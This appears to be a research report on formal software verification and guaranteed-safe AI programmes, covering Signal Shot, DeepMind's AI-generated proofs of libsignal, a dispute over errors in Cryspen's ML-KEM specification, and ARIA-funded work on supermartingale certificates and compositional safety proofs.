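BAIF's main project on real software is Signal Shot, an attempt to verify the Signal messaging protocol and the Rust code that implements it. BAIF launched it in April 2026 with Signal and the Lean FRO, a nonprofit that develops Lean. Signal's protocols had already been formally analyzed. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes the verification company Cryspen's work on them since 2023. Signal Shot aims to connect proofs about the protocol to proofs about the code.

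Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, set out the method with BAIF colleagues:

1. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. People write a specification for each function as a Lean theorem.
3. AI agents write the proofs.
4. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that they are readable and easy to maintain.

Their example comes from curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. The library does arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19 and stores each number in five 64-bit pieces. After some operations the pieces grow too large, and a function has to shrink them. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by p, the function can multiply the overflow from the top piece by 19 and add it to the bottom one. This is fast, but it is hard to see that it is correct. The specification is much simpler.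 It requires that every output piece stay below a fixed bound and that the output equal the input modulo p.

The project has three stages. In the first, one group proves security properties of the abstract protocols against a model of an attacker, while another proves that individual functions are correct. The second stage connects these proofs so that the security results apply to the code. The third covers how messaging sessions are managed and what happens when several protocols run together.

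The Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) had begun verifying curve25519-dalek with Verus before the launch. Its undated progress page, *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, has a table of 607 functions, of which 84 had specifications and 43 of those were proved. In May 2026, Tan described the library as formally verified, so the count may be out of date. Tan also turned the library into a test for AI provers working in Lean, and the early results were weak.

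BAIF is building VeriLib to keep track of such projects. It extracts lists of functions from Rust, Verus and Lean code, showing which other functions each one calls and whether it has a specification and a finished proof. It then merges the lists into one map. VeriLib also flags every assumption and gap in a proof, which makes it harder to call a library verified when only part of it is.

### DeepMind's Signal proof

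In November 2026, Google DeepMind overtook much of this plan. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to prove key security properties of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of its protocol. These include forward secrecy, which means a key stolen today does not expose earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes safe again after a temporary break-in.

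These are the first proofs to connect a widely used cryptographic protocol's security guarantees to its unmodified code, which was the goal of Signal Shot's second stage. They also apply to the machine code that the processor runs, whereas a proof that goes through Aeneas is about the Rust source and relies on the Rust compiler to translate it correctly.

The work took four weeks. AI models helped translate Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). AI agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, mostly specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

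The agents found no new flaws in libsignal. To test the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure. According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the proofs don't cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or leaks through timing or power use. Signal Shot still has a role in those areas, and perhaps in producing proofs that engineers can read and update when Signal changes its code.

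Nobody will read 6.5 million lines, so much depends on Lean's checker. The mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that can let a checker accept a false statement, and recommends extra tests for AI-written Lean code. One safeguard is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. A June 2026 talk from Lean describes a public site that compares such checkers.

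### The ML-KEM dispute

A perfect checker would still accept a proof of the wrong specification, and a dispute in February 2026 showed that even experts write wrong specifications. The dispute concerned ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on a secret key in a way that should resist quantum computers. Cryspen had written a Rust implementation and a formal version of the standard in the verification language F*. The formal version contained an error that was not in the standard itself.

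ML-KEM shortens numbers before sending them and expands them on arrival. To expand a d-bit number y, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then rounding down:

⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for shortening. With d = 4 and y = 0, the specification gave 1664/16 = 104 instead of the correct 0.

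The security firm Symbolic Software reported this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, where "CE Labs" stands for Cryspen. The firm claimed that the specification was wrong for every input at all five values of d that ML-KEM uses, which is a slight exaggeration because at d = 11 both formulas turn 0 into 0. It also found that the specification for encryption left out a required step, and that under a supporting lemma, 12-bit values (0 to 4095) would fit in a single bit.

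Cryspen's Rust code used the correct formulas, so an attempt to prove that it met the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, this never happened because the default settings made F* accept the relevant modules without checking them, even though Cryspen's documentation listed them as verified.

The same mistake would be more dangerous in vericoding, where the AI writes the program to fit the specification. The AI would produce code that turns 0 into 104, with a valid proof. Testing the specification on an input of 0 would reveal the error, which the proof checker would miss.

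Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had published a defence of the company's methods on 12 February in response to earlier bug reports, titled *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and that the known bugs were in unverified parts around it. He also acknowledged that researchers had twice found errors in the specifications of HACL*, an older verified library, over nine years of use. He thinks verified libraries need testing and manual review as much as any others.

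Bhargavan's post does not address the specification errors because Symbolic Software published them later. The two accounts conflict on one point. Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever ran the slowest proofs. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extended the criticism to Cryspen's translation tools.

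The dispute matters for Signal Shot because Cryspen co-hosted the workshop where BAIF announced the project, and Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, wrote that the company intended to contribute its tools. VeriLib's map of unproved assumptions would have exposed the skipped checks, provided it read the build settings correctly, but it would not have shown that 1664 was the wrong number.

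### Overlap with ARIA

ARIA's cybersecurity projects and Signal Shot divide the work between people, AI and a proof checker in the same way, and both focus on software that attackers have good reason to target. ARIA looks for mistakes in a specification by paying a red team to attack each result, which can reveal a danger that nobody thought to specify. Signal Shot is a public project that invites outsiders to help write specifications and proofs, so it depends more on volunteers noticing what is missing.

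These projects and ARIA's will probably duplicate some work, since every team that verifies software needs basic definitions, translation tools and a record of what it has proved. CSLib and Aeneas could spare ARIA's teams some of it. VeriLib resembles part of the toolkit ARIA is funding, which must store specifications and proofs and track their versions. But ARIA's toolkit must also handle models of physical systems and probabilities, while VeriLib handles only code.

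Atlas's original plan complements ARIA's more closely than Atlas's current strategy does, because the original centred on tools for writing and checking the specifications that Ammann regards as increasingly important. The new strategy could still help if one of the organisations Atlas creates takes up that work.

The links between Atlas, BAIF and ARIA are mostly informal. Atlas had no ARIA funding as of April 2024. ARIA is not one of Signal Shot's three organisers, nor is it among the collaborators Tegmark listed at the launch, although Atlas is, through Rademaker. ARIA draws on BAIF's work most visibly in using the vericoding results to justify its own cybersecurity call.

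The work of all three now also overlaps with that of the AI companies. If DeepMind can verify Signal's core code in four weeks, a public funder adds less by paying for another proof of the same kind. It may add more by choosing targets that companies neglect, or by paying people to scrutinise specifications. DeepMind's method is still expensive, and Chaudhuri has said it is a long way from covering all the world's software.

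TA1.1's mathematics could matter most for ruling out side-channel attacks, which both DeepMind and BAIF leave out. In these attacks, an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a chip takes to use it or how much power the chip draws. Ruling that out requires a model of the chip as a physical object, with ranges for quantities that nobody knows exactly. ARIA asked the cohort to make this kind of model possible.

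## Which people and techniques does the cohort share with academic formal-methods groups?

Most of the cohort's projects are at universities, so the cohort is largely made up of academic formal-methods groups. Projects outside universities can have academic ties too. For example, Matteo Capucci, whom ARIA lists as an independent researcher, also gives the University of Strathclyde as an affiliation.

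ARIA often paid people to extend research they had already begun. The clearest examples are Alessandro Abate at Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, who published papers on supermartingale certificates both before and after the funding.

### How a supermartingale certificate works

A supermartingale certificate can prove a limit on the chance that a random process ever goes wrong. It is a function V that assigns a number to each state of the system, and it must meet three conditions:

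- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 on every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V(start). This follows from stopping each run of the process as soon as it becomes unsafe. V does not rise on average, so its average over all runs never exceeds V(start). V is at least 1 when an unsafe run stops and at least 0 in every other run, so the fraction of unsafe runs is at most V(start). In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), Abate, Giacobbe and Roy credit this rule to a 1965 paper by Harold Kushner.

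Suppose a repair crew starts the day with two faults to fix. At each step, either a new fault arrives, with probability 0.3, or the crew fixes one, with probability 0.7. The crew goes home when the backlog reaches 0, and the plant becomes unsafe if it reaches 10. Writing x for the backlog, one certificate is

V(x) = (7/3)^(x−10).

V(10) is 1, as the second condition requires. A new fault multiplies V by 7/3 and a repair multiplies it by 3/7, so the average multiplier per step is 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. V therefore stays level on average, and the risk is at most V(2) = (3/7)⁸, or about 0.0011. This is slightly above the exact risk of 0.0009 because V is still a little above zero when the backlog is 0 and the danger has passed.

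Checking this certificate takes one line of arithmetic, even though the claim covers every possible sequence of faults and repairs. But the proof assumes that faults arrive with probability 0.3. If the probability is actually 0.4, each step multiplies V by 1.19 on average and the certificate fails. The true risk is then 0.022, about 19 times the certified limit.

An engineer who knows only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.4 can use V(x) = 1.5^(x−10) instead. Its average value stays constant at 0.4 and falls at any lower probability. This gives a limit of 0.039 for the whole range. That is much weaker than 0.0011, but it holds even if the probability changes from step to step or an adversary chooses it. ARIA wanted the cohort's languages to provide guarantees that combine chance with Knightian uncertainty, and this is the simplest case.

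If the probability is unknown but fixed, the limit can be tighter. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats the unknown probability as part of the system's state, so the certificate can depend on it. For the repair crew, with p as the probability of a new fault, V(p, x) = ((1−p)/p)^(x−10) gives a separate limit for each p.

| Probability of a new fault | Exact risk | Limit from (7/3)^(x−10) | Limit from 1.5^(x−10) | Limit from V(p, x) |
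|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.039 | 0.0011 |
| 0.35 | 0.0050 | none | 0.039 | 0.0071 |
| 0.40 | 0.022 | none | 0.039 | 0.039 |

Mallik works in Madrid and Žikelić in Singapore, and neither leads a TA1.1 project. Their software automatically finds certificates for systems described by polynomials, and they tested it on random walks over continuous ranges of values.

### What ARIA added to Abate and Giacobbe's work

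Abate and Giacobbe were already publishing together in 2021, when they and three colleagues released FOSSIL, a tool that uses neural networks to find certificates. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the method as a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network on sampled states until it seems to meet the conditions for a certificate. The verifier then searches the whole range of states for one where a condition fails. It usually uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. If the solver finds such a state, the learner trains on that state too. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate, regardless of how it was trained.

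Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues applied the same idea to chip designs in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), using a certificate that involves no probabilities. They build an automaton that detects violations of the specification. A run of the chip violates the specification only if the automaton passes through certain marked states infinitely often. They then train a network whose output drops every time the automaton leaves a marked state and never rises. The output cannot drop forever, so a violation is impossible.

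They tested this on 194 standard hardware problems. For any time limit under five hours, their prototype solved on average 60% more problems than the academic tool ABC and 11% more than the leading commercial one. That is impressive for a first implementation, given that industry has spent decades on such tools. The paper appeared in October 2024, six months before Abate, Giacobbe and Roy's paper on quantitative certificates, which lists ARIA among its funders. The earlier paper is therefore better evidence of what Giacobbe brought to the cohort than of what the cohort has produced.

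By 2024, Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy had also developed certificates for ω-regular properties of random systems. These properties are a broad class of requirements on behaviour over unlimited time, such as "every alarm eventually gets a response". The certificates could show only that a system meets its requirement with probability one, a standard that many useful systems miss. The 2025 paper extended them to lower probabilities by using two functions. One puts an upper limit on the chance that the system leaves some region, and the other shows that the system meets its requirement if it stays there.

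Their running example is proving a lower bound on the chance of ruin for a gambler who starts with $10 and, on each turn, wins $1 with probability 0.51 or otherwise loses $1. With a ceiling set at $50, the first function shows that the gambler reaches the ceiling with probability at most 0.38. The second function is the distance to the ceiling, which shrinks by two cents a turn on average, so the gambler cannot stay between $0 and $50 forever. The chance of ruin is therefore at least 0.62. Raising the ceiling to $200 improves the bound to 0.6702, close to the true value of 0.6703.

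Finding such functions automatically is harder. For a gambler who starts with $50, the team's software took 59 seconds to prove that the chance of reaching $100 before falling below $10 is between 0.807 and 0.880. The true value is about 0.83.

A month later, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presented a different certificate for the same class of requirements. This team worked at institutes in Austria, Spain and Singapore. Both teams described their certificate as the first of its kind. The field would probably have reached this result about as soon without ARIA.

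The 2025 method inherited another weakness from the 2024 certificates. Some systems meet their requirement but have no certificate of this form, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system violates its requirement. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026), also supported by ARIA, solves this problem for systems whose states can be listed, even if the list is infinite. If such a system meets an ω-regular requirement with probability one, a certificate of the paper's new form exists. If the probability is lower, certificates can approximate it as closely as desired.

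They illustrate the problem with a casino that gives a gambler $1 and then lends without limit. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent and slightly unfair once the gambler is in debt. With probability one, the gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there. But the expected number of solvent turns is infinite, and the older certificates exist only when that number is finite.

A certificate can be hard to find even when one is known to exist. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), Abate, Contro and colleagues at Oxford and Birmingham suggest obtaining certificates from reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Many such methods estimate a value function, the total reward the system can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. They proved that, with suitable rewards, subtracting the value function from a constant gives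 a valid certificate. The proof assumes that the system meets its requirement with probability one and that certain expected waiting times have an upper limit.

The team tested the idea on a 20-by-20 maze with eight requirements. The certificates were valid for all eight strategies that met their requirement and for none of the eight that did not. But the team calculated the value functions exactly, which is possible only in small worlds. A trained network would give an approximation, which might fail the check.

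The main limitation of all this work is scale. The probabilistic examples involve gamblers, random walks and mazes, far from ARIA's target of neural networks with 100 million parameters. Abate lists scalable methods and well-maintained software among the field's needs. One newer method replaces the SMT solver with statistics from the training samples, which scales better but gives a high-confidence estimate instead of a proof.

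Certificates may also be useful after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a framework for monitoring both Abate's and Henzinger's versions while a system runs. In the repair example, a monitor could detect that V was rising on average and warn that faults were arriving faster than the model allowed, although one short run might provide too little evidence. ARIA's original gatekeeper plan included this kind of monitor.

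### Joining certificates together

A power grid is too large for anyone to find a single certificate that covers all of it. The cohort's category theorists work on the rules for assembling a proof about a whole system from proofs about its parts. David Jaz Myers of Topos already had a general theory of how to connect systems. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) adds safety proofs to that theory. An ARIA grant supported each author.

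Assume-guarantee reasoning is a long-established method in which the proof about each component assumes something about its inputs and guarantees something about its outputs. Capucci and Myers describe a component as a Moore machine, which has a state, a rule for updating the state when an input arrives, and an output that depends only on the current state. Certifying the component takes two proofs:

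- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

An engineer connects several components by checking that their guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply each component's assumption. In the water heater, the thermometer guarantees a reading within 1°C of the truth. The controller assumes this and guarantees that the burner is off whenever it checks and the water is at 56°C or more. The tank assumes the controller's guarantee and guarantees water below 57°C. If someone installs a different thermometer with the same guarantee, only the proof about the thermometer has to change. ARIA asked for this property in its 2024 call.

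The reasoning is sound, although it might look circular because the tank's temperature determines the thermometer's reading, which determines what happens to the tank. Each output depends only on the current state, so a guarantee about the present relies only on assumptions about earlier moments.

The new idea is that the two proofs have the same form as the machine's own two rules, one for updating and one for output. A certified machine is therefore an ordinary machine built from sets that each have a marked "safe" part, and the existing mathematics for wiring machines together also applies to wiring their proofs together. The same approach covers random processes and differential equations. For differential equations, the proofs use Lyapunov functions, the deterministic counterparts of supermartingale certificates.

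Capucci and Myers thank Giacobbe and Roy for helpful discussions, along with David Corfield, who leads another TA1.1 project. The category theorists and the certificate researchers are evidently talking to each other, which was one of ARIA's aims in assembling the cohort. They have not yet combined their results in a working tool. The paper focuses on the algebra and leaves practical software to future work.

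### Shared tools and personal links

The closest technical link between the cohort and the wider field is the SMT solver. Abate's learner-verifier loop comes from a 2006 program-synthesis paper that Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley co-wrote. Clark Barrett of Stanford co-wrote the handbook chapter that Abate cites on SMT solvers. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy use the solver Z3 to search for certificates. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, later started Lean, the proof assistant used in Signal Shot.

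Abate, Seshia and Barrett also signed the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, as did Ammann, Tegmark and Omohundro. Dalrymple and colleagues called it a position paper. Signing it shows that people agree about aims, but not that they do research together. TA1.1 has 25 leaders across 22 projects, and Abate is the only one among the paper's 17 authors. His work with Giacobbe and Roy is a much stronger connection, because the three have written proofs and software together for years.

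Barrett has the most links to the software projects. A June 2026 talk from Lean lists him on the steering committee of CSLib, the computer science library, with affiliations at Stanford and Amazon. De Moura is also on the committee and has an Amazon affiliation. *Neural Model Checking* has four authors, two of whom worked at Amazon Web Services. Amazon has therefore employed people close to both the cohort and the Lean projects, but this doesn't show that the two have a joint project.

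Barrett is also one of the 16 collaborators Tegmark listed for Signal Shot in April 2026. None of the 25 TA1.1 leaders is on that list. The most likely reason is that Signal Shot has little use for models of physical systems or ranges of probabilities. It needs cryptographers, such as Cas Cremers and Yevgeniy Dodis, and people who build verification tools, such as Son Ho of the Aeneas project. The list covers only named collaborators at one date, so it does not rule out informal help.

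People from these separate projects can meet at the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series. *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg, a co-author of the vericoding benchmark. Ehrenborg belongs to both the Beneficial AI Foundation and PIBBSS, the research organisation that Ammann listed as an affiliation on the 2024 paper. The event page for the series' *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* records 52 attendees.

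Ehrenborg presented a second, harder benchmark that uses specifications from curve25519-dalek, the cryptographic library in Signal. People had checked these specifications by hand. An expert can take days to prove that a single function meets its specification. In early tests, the small model GPT-5-mini reproduced 17 of the 65 Lean proofs.

An older programme brought such groups into much closer contact. In 2012 the US defence research agency DARPA began High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), in which universities and companies used formal methods throughout to rebuild the software of a small drone and later of an unmanned Boeing helicopter. The HACMS teams had to make their separate proofs and tools work together in one aircraft, whereas the TA1.1 teams have so far had only a shared document as a common goal. The helicopter ran the verified seL4 microkernel. A red team, like those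 ARIA now uses, started with control of one part of the helicopter's software and could not break into the rest. Mike Dodds, a researcher at Galois, one of the HACMS companies, is on Signal Shot's list.
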